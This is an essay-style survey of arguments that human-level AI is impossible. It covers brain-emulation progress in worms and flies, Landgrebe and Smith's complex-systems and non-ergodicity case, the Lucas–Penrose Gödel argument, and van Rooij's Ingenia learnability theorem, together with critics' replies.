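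A computer needs memory as well as speed. A Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, which would fill about 35,000 of these chips. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that memory is also the bottleneck for simulating a mouse brain. It estimates that the simulation takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well within the reach of one chip, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is more than any single chip has.

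In his estimates, Carlsmith also assumes that someone already has the right software. Landgrebe and Smith ask where the model will come from. They say their argument is not about speed or hardware, so a faster chip would not address it.

### The worm

The best place to look for an answer is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Its nervous system has 302 neurons, joined by about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions. Biologists published a map of these connections, called a connectome, in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images.

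More than three decades later, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project that has been trying to simulate the worm since 2011, told Carlsmith's organisation that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. OpenWorm's simulation can crawl, but researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the gates that control a neuron's voltage, so the project borrowed values from other animals. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back.

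An experiment published in 2023 helps explain the difficulty. Francesco Randi and his co-workers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one class of these chemicals.

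Newer models do better in some respects. BAAIWorm (2024) links simulated neurons, body and surroundings in a loop and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards an attractive substance. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. These networks copy the pattern of activity without using the worm's actual wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation, because they reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original.

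### The fly

Work on the fruit fly has gone surprisingly well by comparison. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of the whole adult brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. It adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connectome supplies the strength of each connection. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts the model's accuracy at 95 percent, though the study was about feeding and grooming, a small part of what a fly does.

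This shows that wiring alone can carry a good deal of information about what neurons do. Surprisingly, the approach works better on a fly than on a worm with only a few hundred neurons. One possible reason is that most worm neurons don't fire in all-or-nothing pulses, so a simple threshold rule suits them poorly.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu works, said it had connected this brain model to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released the brain model, which was already public, but not its link to the body. The link was the new part, and the part where a model can most easily go wrong.

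In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and his co-workers (2026) connected the connectome of the roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly. The worm's neurons received sensations from the fly's body, and a separate artificial network, trained by trial and error, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated animal's walk looked highly realistic. Tuthill calls the result biologically meaningless, because the trained network can make almost any brain look like the right one. The journal's reviewers judged the evidence for this basic claim solid, but asked for more extensive analysis.

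After researchers released a connectome of the male fly's whole central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, including Beat Saber, in which a player slices blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly was overtrained on one song and made little use of visual input.

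### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Making a connectome requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue, cut it into slices less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each fibre from one image to the next. The images show which neurons touch, but they reveal very little about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine how strong a signal is and how easily a neuron fires. A connectome also records only one moment. It leaves out the rules by which synapses change, and an emulation without them could not learn.

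Recordings from living animals could supply some of this, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. For the worm the best figure is about half. It is also rare to have a connectome and good recordings from the same individual. Mapping has advanced much further in small animals than in large ones:

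| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Fruit fly | Over 125,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

Even in the two cubic millimetres, most of the tracing is unchecked. In the human sample, people have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 neurons out of about 16,000. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

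This record supports Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the model and its starting conditions are extremely hard to get. It is much less clear that it supports their stronger claim, that nobody can ever get them, because the worm's modellers have never had the data they say they need. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, and then find out which details a faithful model requires. If someone does this for the worm and the models still fail outside the situations they were fitted to, Landgrebe and Smith's position will look much stronger. A worm model that worked in new situations would count against them, since a worm living in a changing environment is a complex system by their definition.

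### Doing the same work another way

All of this matters less if engineers don't need to copy the brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book, Rapaport (2024) points out that they treat software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system" as the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, says that the goal is functional equivalence, meaning a machine that does the same job by whatever means. Similarly, two children can both work out that 25 × 16 is 400, one by long multiplication and the other by doubling the first number and halving the second to get 50 × 8 and then 100 × 4.

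Rapaport adds that there is no generic human brain to copy. People vary widely in intelligence, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. It doesn't have to be perfect either, since people aren't. No human driver has the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which Landgrebe and Smith want from self-driving cars.

A permanent failure to emulate the brain would leave open whether some other machine can do its work. The usual comparison is with flight. For centuries people tried and failed to fly by building wings that flapped, which showed how hard it is to copy a bird. The aircraft that eventually succeeded had fixed wings and a propeller. Tuthill's walking fly is a small example of the same point, since it walks even though it is worthless as a model of a fly.

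The comparison has limits because everyone can see whether a machine is off the ground, while intelligence covers an open-ended range of tasks. A machine could match people on every familiar task and still fail on a new one. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because the diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar but much more general case against functional equivalence, arguing that no amount of data can prepare a machine for the situations people handle every day.

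## Can the behaviour of something as complex as a person be modelled?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first made this case at book length in August 2022. *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a symposium on the book, notes that ChatGPT came out only a few months later. Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition in 2025 and restated the argument in their paper of October 2026. The book concentrates on how hard it is to model a brain, while the paper puts more weight on how hard it is to learn from data about a world that keeps changing.

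### The argument

In slightly simplified form, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, people need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
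5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have disputed the premises. Rapaport's point about functional equivalence, for example, is an objection to the claim that emulation is the only way.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A mechanical watch is complicated, but a few equations capture how it runs, and Landgrebe and Smith call anything like that a "logic system". A complex system is different in seven ways, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out. (This is Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, and neither Herbert nor Jamie.)

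- Its make-up changes, as parts come and go and new kinds of part appear.
- Its parts differ in kind and affect one another in different ways, as the molecules in a cell do.
- All the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, a property that takes some explaining.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, as food does for an animal.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
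- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. Fjelland reports in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024) that they think nobody can model even an archaeon, one of the simplest living things, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it.

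Fjelland also repeats Landgrebe and Smith's example of a pause in conversation. How long a speaker should wait before replying depends on whether the people are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their standing and feelings, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. A programmer could write a rule for any one of these cases, but Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could write a rule, or train a model, to cover them all.

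### What "non-ergodic" means

If one person rolls a die a thousand times, the average will be close to 3.5, as it will if a thousand people each roll a die once. A process is ergodic when these two kinds of average agree, so that watching one case for long enough reveals what is typical of all cases. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle over time. They say this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle. In a non-ergodic process, what an observer sees in one case may depend on how it started and what has happened since.

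They take a second example from the physicist Ole Peters, who published it in 2019. A player bets everything she has on a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5 percent a round.

Suppose she starts with $100 and plays two rounds. The four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, the same as two gains of 5 percent would give, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run she loses about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

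The gap becomes enormous with time. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about $13,000, while a player who has thrown 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players finish with more than they started with, and the average is high because a few of them win vast fortunes.

### A program that copes

A very short program can do well at this game. It stakes a quarter of its money each round, so heads multiplies its total by 1.125 and tails multiplies it by 0.9. In the long run, its money grows by a factor of √(1.125 × 0.9) a round, or about 0.6 percent. With 50 heads and 50 tails, $100 becomes $186.

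A quarter is in fact the best fraction to stake. If the program stakes a fraction f, one head and one tail multiply its money by

(1 + 0.5f) × (1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

which is largest when f = 0.25. A program that started without knowing the odds or the payoffs could estimate them by watching other players for a few hundred rounds. It still couldn't predict a single toss, and it wouldn't have to.

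Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise. They say that its easily calculated averages do not mean people can treat non-ergodic phenomena as regular, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. The warning is fair, because very little in a marriage or a stock market is as stable as the coin's odds, which never change.

But the warning also weakens the example as support for their own case. The game is non-ergodic and a trivial program handles it, so being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a process too hard for machines. If machines can't handle real life, the reason must be that it lacks recurrent patterns, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. People plainly find many patterns in one another's behaviour, since they could hardly hold a conversation otherwise.

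Whether a process is ergodic also depends on what we measure, as Landgrebe and Smith's definition allows. If we instead measure the logarithm of each round's factor in the coin game, heads gives +0.405 and tails gives −0.511, for an average of −0.053. The average over many players now matches the average for one player over many rounds, so the same game is ergodic by this measure. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith call human beings and their environment non-ergodic without saying which measurable quantity they mean.

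### From past data to new situations

In machine learning, developers train a network to make its average error small on a set of examples, but they care about its average error on the cases it will meet later. A small error on the examples is good evidence of a small error on later cases only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common among the examples as it is among the later cases.

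Suppose a spam filter misfiles 2 percent of 10,000 new emails picked at random. If its true error rate on such emails were 4 percent or more, the chance of a result this good would be below one in 2,900. That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only emails of the same sort. It does not cover next year's spam, whose writers may have studied the filter.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic. Nobody can collect an adequate sample of them, so a machine will always encounter situations outside its training. Good results in training and testing therefore provide "no guarantee as to future performance". Landgrebe and Smith raise the same objection to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The theorem applies only if there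 is a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that one describes human behaviour.

Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a largely favourable review, uses driverless cars to explain the worry that a system can change the behaviour it learned from. Developers train the cars on today's traffic. Once many of them are on the road, other drivers and other cars adjust to them, and the traffic no longer matches what the developers recorded.

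This is a real problem, which engineers call distribution shift. But it is different from non-ergodicity, and the argument moves from one to the other too quickly. The coin game is non-ergodic, but its odds are the same in every round, so there is no shift. Shift can also occur in an ergodic system. If a region's wet and dry spells alternate at random and last ten years on average, its weather is ergodic, because over many centuries its record would look like that of any other such region. A program that learned only from a dry spell would still face a shift when the rains came.

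A model can also lack a guarantee of being right without failing. The one-number network described earlier learned to multiply by 3 from a single example, in which 2 gives 6. Given a 7, which it has never seen, it answers 21. That is correct if the true rule is "multiply by 3", but wrong if the rule is "square the number and add 2", which also turns 2 into 6 but turns 7 into 51. The example fits both rules, so the network has no guarantee of being right, though it may still be right every time. People have no guarantee either. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past, yet people still learn from experience.

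### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics?

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say that the models they have in mind cannot exist "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and that no shortcoming of data, computers or human brains is to blame. They compare this to the halting problem. Rapaport replies that Turing had a proof and that Landgrebe and Smith have none. In his view, they show that nobody today has a method for fully modelling complex systems, but conclude that there can never be one.

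Landgrebe and Smith say that a new method to close the gap would require a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists of the rank of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He suggests that someone living before Newton could have argued in the same way that physics would never be understood. Saba finds the book's case very convincing for known mathematics, but he too is wary of saying "never".

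The 2026 paper comes closer to Rapaport's reading. Landgrebe and Smith now write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, with or without computers. This is a claim about what people can do, although in the book they had said that the limits of human brains were not the reason. The claim may well be true, but unlike Turing's theorem, it is one that a clever enough person could overturn.

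One of the book's examples of mathematical impossibility is an exact formula for the paths of several bodies that pull on one another by gravity. Simon notes that NASA has managed very well with approximations instead. In 2022 its DART spacecraft hit an asteroid about 160 metres across, some seven million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course. Simon accepts that weather and markets are much harder to model than asteroids, because their parts and rules keep changing, but he doubts that good enough approximations are impossible in principle.

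Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they never required a perfect model, although Rapaport often writes as if they had. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes their definition, under which a model is adequate if its errors make no difference to its makers' purpose. This makes their position more reasonable but harder to prove. They have to show that every possible model will have errors that matter, and to do that they would need to say how accurate a model must be. They already accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right.

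Saba also objects to the claim that people must be able to model a thing before they can build it. Programmers can write self-rewriting programs that run on ordinary computers, even though no general method can predict what all such programs will do. Trained networks are a more familiar example, since their builders often cannot predict what the networks will do.

### People don't have complete models either

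Simon mainly criticises how Landgrebe and Smith use the word "coping". They say that people cope with a world full of complex systems, and that a machine could do so only with adequate models of those systems. Simon points out that people can't predict where a hurricane will strike next month, and that their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models, which are approximate and often wrong. So either imperfect models are enough for coping, or people can't cope either and it is unfair to demand it of a machine.

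In the longer paper he describes how people manage without exact predictions. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. People rely on rules of thumb that work fairly well most of the time, and a computer can follow such rules too. Rapaport argues that a complete model would even get in the way, because anyone who attended to every detail of a situation would never act.

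If people act well without a complete model of their surroundings, acting well can't require one. The steam-engine governor, which Simon also discusses, is a mechanical example. Two weights spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again. This keeps the engine's speed steady without predicting changes in its load. By Landgrebe and Smith's standards, the governor is a plain logic system. A person, however, can handle many more kinds of surprise than the one it handles.

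Simon makes a similar reply about the brain. A forecaster cannot say exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, it may be impossible to predict every choice a particular person will make. That would matter to anyone who hoped to survive death as a computer copy, but an AGI only needs human-level intelligence and doesn't have to copy anyone. Simon compares this to early drum machines, which people used to make music even though the machines could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

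He also questions whether computers are so different from complex systems. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours, often the only way to find out what will happen is to run the program. A neural network's settings keep changing during training, and they can get stuck in one region of possible values and never reach the rest, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that a program can produce output like a complex system's without being one. That may be right, but they define AGI by how adequately it copes with problems, so only the output matters for their purposes.

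Fjelland agrees that AGI is impossible but thinks machines may still come to rule the world in a less literal sense, through their effects on the people who depend on them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader of the blog sees some merit in the points about complexity but thinks the book rests very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions".

### Why brains and not machines?

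Landgrebe and Smith agree that people manage without mathematical models of their surroundings, and even without any preparation. But they argue that a computer needs such a model, because it can only carry out algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.

But an algorithm need not model the situation it deals with. The betting program has a rule for how much to stake but does not predict how the coin will land. And if the brain's workings are computable, which Landgrebe and Smith do not rule out, some program could respond as adequately as a person does. The remaining question is whether anyone can find that program or train a network to do the same job.

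It is also doubtful that brains face new situations unprepared. A person who handles one well has years of childhood behind her and, before that, a very long history of evolution, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves credit for people's ability to cope. Natural selection could only favour what had worked in past surroundings, yet it produced brains that can deal with aeroplanes and tax returns. So at least once, a process that worked only on the past led to something that copes well with novelty. However, evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms to work with, so its success doesn't prove that engineers can repeat it.

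Landgrebe and Smith have a more specific reason for thinking machines will fall short. They say that much of human intelligence is practical, works below the level of consciousness, and leaves no data to train on. This is plausible for a skill such as calming a frightened child, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. A robot can collect its own data by acting in the world, as Go programs did by playing against themselves, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. People will have to find out by trying how far the method extends to situations that have neither.

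Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail if testers keep giving them new material absent from their training, because the machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words they have not met before. Taken literally, this is already false. Most long sentences that people type into a language model have never been written before, and the model usually produces a sensible reply. The prediction must therefore be about new kinds of situation, and to test it someone would have to say beforehand what counts as a new kind and how well people do in the same situations. Landgrebe and Smith expect tests that resist gaming by developers to confirm their prediction, but in the same paper they say they are confident that nobody can design such a test.

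## Does mathematics rule out a machine with human intelligence?

Rapaport objected that Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's halting problem but have no proof like Turing's. Other sceptics start from theorems. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no program can match a human mathematician. Van Rooij and colleagues use computational complexity theory to argue that nobody could train a human-like machine in a realistic amount of time. If either argument worked as a proof, better engineering could not overturn it.

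### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A computer can check any proof in such a system, and if it ran forever it could list every theorem. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statement about whole numbers.

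Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. For any system F, he could then construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then F could also verify that proof and so prove the opposite of G, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

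Penrose also gives a version with computer programs. Suppose a program A takes two numbers, q and n, and stops only if it has correctly determined that program number q will run forever on input n.

1. Take the program that reads a number n and runs A on the pair (n, n). This program has a number of its own, say k.
2. Give program k its own number as input, so that it runs A on (k, k).
3. If this run stopped, A would have established that program k runs forever on the input k. But program k on the input k is this very run, which has just stopped.
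4. So the run never stops. Program k does run forever on the input k, and A can never establish it.

Anyone who follows these steps and trusts A now knows something that A cannot establish.

### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas drew a conclusion about people from this in a 1961 article, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It is still in use. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), a blog essay, sets it out as part of a case against AGI. In the first person, the argument runs like this:

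1. Suppose my mathematical ability is a formal system F, so that I can establish exactly what F proves.
2. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
3. F cannot prove that sentence.
4. So I can establish something that F can't, and I am not F.
5. F could have been any formal system, so no formal system, and no computer program, captures my ability.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the gap in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove that conditional statement too. I can establish something F can't prove only if I also know that F is consistent, and in this argument F is a complete description of everything I can establish in mathematics. That description would probably be too long for me to read, let alone check.

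Mathematicians have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be basic laws of logic. He had designed the system himself, but he did not see that the axioms led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902.

Penrose replied that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them. He meant the beliefs that mathematicians accept as beyond doubt, which he thought they could hardly regard as unsound. In *Shadows of the Mind* he based a second argument on this. Suppose I am F. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that F proves only truths. I also trust whatever follows from F together with the assumption that I am F, and I call this larger system F′. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ was supposed to contain everything I can establish on that assumption,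 so the assumption must be false.

In a 1995 review, Chalmers argued that a reasoner certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. The contradiction therefore gives no reason to reject the idea that I am F. It is at least as good a reason to reject the idea that I know I am sound. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, informally describe a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which holds that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness.

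### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had already given another answer in a 1947 lecture. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems leave open how intelligent a machine might be if it can make mistakes. People guess, make errors and retract some of them. A program can do the same, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what such a program will eventually get right. Language models are not consistent systems, since they sometimes contradict themselves within a single conversation.

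The theorem also may not mark a difference between people and machines. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, because his asserting it would make it false. This doesn't make other people more intelligent than he is.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that for each consistent program there is at least one arithmetical truth that the program cannot prove and some person could grasp. Turing pointed out in 1950 that outdoing one machine in this way does not mean outdoing all of them, since another machine might answer correctly. An engineer can also add the missing sentence to F as a new axiom. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every later system extended in the same way, but these sentences have little to do with diagnosing an illness or designing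 a bridge. A machine that could prove none of them could still be far better than people at nearly everything else.

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, where he argued that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, but claimed to have established only that at least one is true. Nothing in the history of mathematics rules out the second. People have wondered since antiquity whether an odd number can equal the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 does (1 + 2 + 3), and nobody has settled the question.

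### Penrose's physics

Penrose accepts the first of Gödel's alternatives, so he needs something in the brain that no computer can reproduce. Ordinary quantum effects are not enough, because Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore proposes that present quantum theory is incomplete. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities, such as two positions of one particle. Penrose thinks that gravity eventually reduces such a state to one of its possibilities, and that no computation can reproduce the outcome. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving material inside them.

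The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would not last long enough to play a part in thinking. Collisions with nearby molecules and ions destroy them, a process called decoherence. He calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that go with thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

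Hameroff and two co-workers replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that a superposition would last 10 to 100 millionths of a second, which is still at least ten times too short, and they suggested ways the cell might shield the microtubules to make it last longer. Even a long-lived superposition would show only that the brain uses quantum physics. Penrose would still need evidence that the collapse is uncomputable, and his main reason for thinking so is the argument from Gödel. Even if he were right about all of this, Chalmers's argument could still hold, because it isn't limited to ordinary computers.

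### A theorem about learning

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they appeal to. Penrose's argument concerns what is computable at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the others concern limits on learning. According to these arguments, a suitable program may exist and run fast enough, but no one could get it by training on a feasible amount of data.

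*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* contains a formal argument of this kind. Van Rooij and her co-authors grant that human thought is computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like program by applying a learning method to examples of human behaviour. They give her data without errors or bias and let her use any learning method that exists or ever will.

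Each example is a pair consisting of a situation *s*, encoded in *n* binary digits, and something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might display in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A picks a human-like behaviour in a randomly drawn situation. The first term on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it, which may shrink as *n* grows but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program has to succeed at least 1.01 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program on each attempt.

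Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia theorem" states that it is intractable. They prove this using another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which they admit is "somewhat unnatural". In that problem, a source produces pairs, each made up of a string of *n* binary digits and an extra digit, 0 or 1. A solver knows in advance that either some short, fast program always predicts the extra digit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The second case still allows a tiny advantage over chance, which could be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for strings of 10,000 digits.

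The solver has to say which case holds. This looks easy, since the cases are so far apart, but in 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is intractable. (Like most results of this sort, the proof relies on an assumption that nearly all experts believe and nobody has proved, roughly that the hardest problems in a large family called NP have no fast solution.)

The Ingenia theorem connects the two problems. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

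1. Treat the strings as situations and the last digits as behaviours, and run her method on samples from the source.
2. Test the program that comes out on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If no short program can beat chance, the method can't produce one that does. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will eventually find a program that beats chance. The answer is right in both cases, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. There is no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist either.

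Van Rooij and colleagues say that any system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that it will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves. They apply the same reasoning to single abilities such as language or perception. They also think engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

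### Bright and dark pictures

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy tests the Ingenia proof by applying it to a very easy task, learning from examples which pictures have an average brightness below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner could work out each picture's average, try every whole number as the dividing line and keep the one that fits the examples best. But if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels bright and dark" throughout the proof, every step goes through as before, and the proof would then show that nobody can learn to sort bright pictures from dark ones.

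The error is in the first step of the procedure, where the samples come from the Perfect-vs-Chance source. That source can be almost anything and need not have any connection with people. Suppose Dr. Ingenia's method learns human behaviour well but fails on samples from this source. The procedure will then sometimes report that no predictor exists when there is one. This wrong answer doesn't create a contradiction, because she only set out to learn human behaviour.

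The proof needs a method that works on every source, and its appendix assumes one that learns "regardless of the distribution". The theorem holds under that assumption, but it is about learning any tractable rule from examples. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that nobody can do this in general.

Van Rooij and her co-authors place one restriction on the source: a computer must be able to generate samples from it quickly. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed this restriction, but he argues that it excludes far too little. A program that quickly generates strings no person would ever write satisfies it. So does a program that quickly scrambles each situation with a cryptographic function, which is designed so that nobody can learn to predict the result.

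Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij warns against the promises of "hyped AI" and repeats the claim that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. The article relies on the theorem and offers no new proof.

### What would repair the proof?

A repaired proof would first have to define human behaviour mathematically. Human behaviour is full of structure, and nobody has a definition that captures all of it. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to consist mostly of surfaces and edges, not random dots. Guerzhoy claims only that no one has ruled out that this structure makes human behaviour learnable.

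The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning method prefer some patterns over others. No method does best on every conceivable problem (the no free lunch theorems make this precise), but a method can suit the problems that actually arise. For example, networks that apply the same small detector everywhere in an image do well on photographs because their bias suits photographs. To prove that learning cannot produce AGI, someone would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour.

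Anyone trying to repair the proof has to account for children, who learn to talk from a limited sample of what the people around them say and do. If the Ingenia theorem covered every way of learning from human behaviour, it would cover children too. A defender could reply that evolution has given children a head start, but that head start is an inductive bias, and the repaired proof would have to show why engineers can never give a machine one that is good enough.

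Another possible repair is to look for an unlearnable part within human behaviour. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose results are very hard to predict from examples. For instance, a spy can encrypt a message by adding secret random digits to it. No learner without those digits, including another spy, could predict what the spy will write, so this failure would hardly count against a machine. In less extreme cases, the data may include the written steps, which makes learning easier. Guerzhoy therefore asks for a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

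Guerzhoy also makes a more general argument from the fact that people exist. If no physical process can produce human-level language in a feasible time, he thinks, then either the assumption about NP is false or the appearance of people on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because evolution never had to imitate anyone from samples. That is a fair answer, but it leaves engineers free to look for methods other than imitation from samples.

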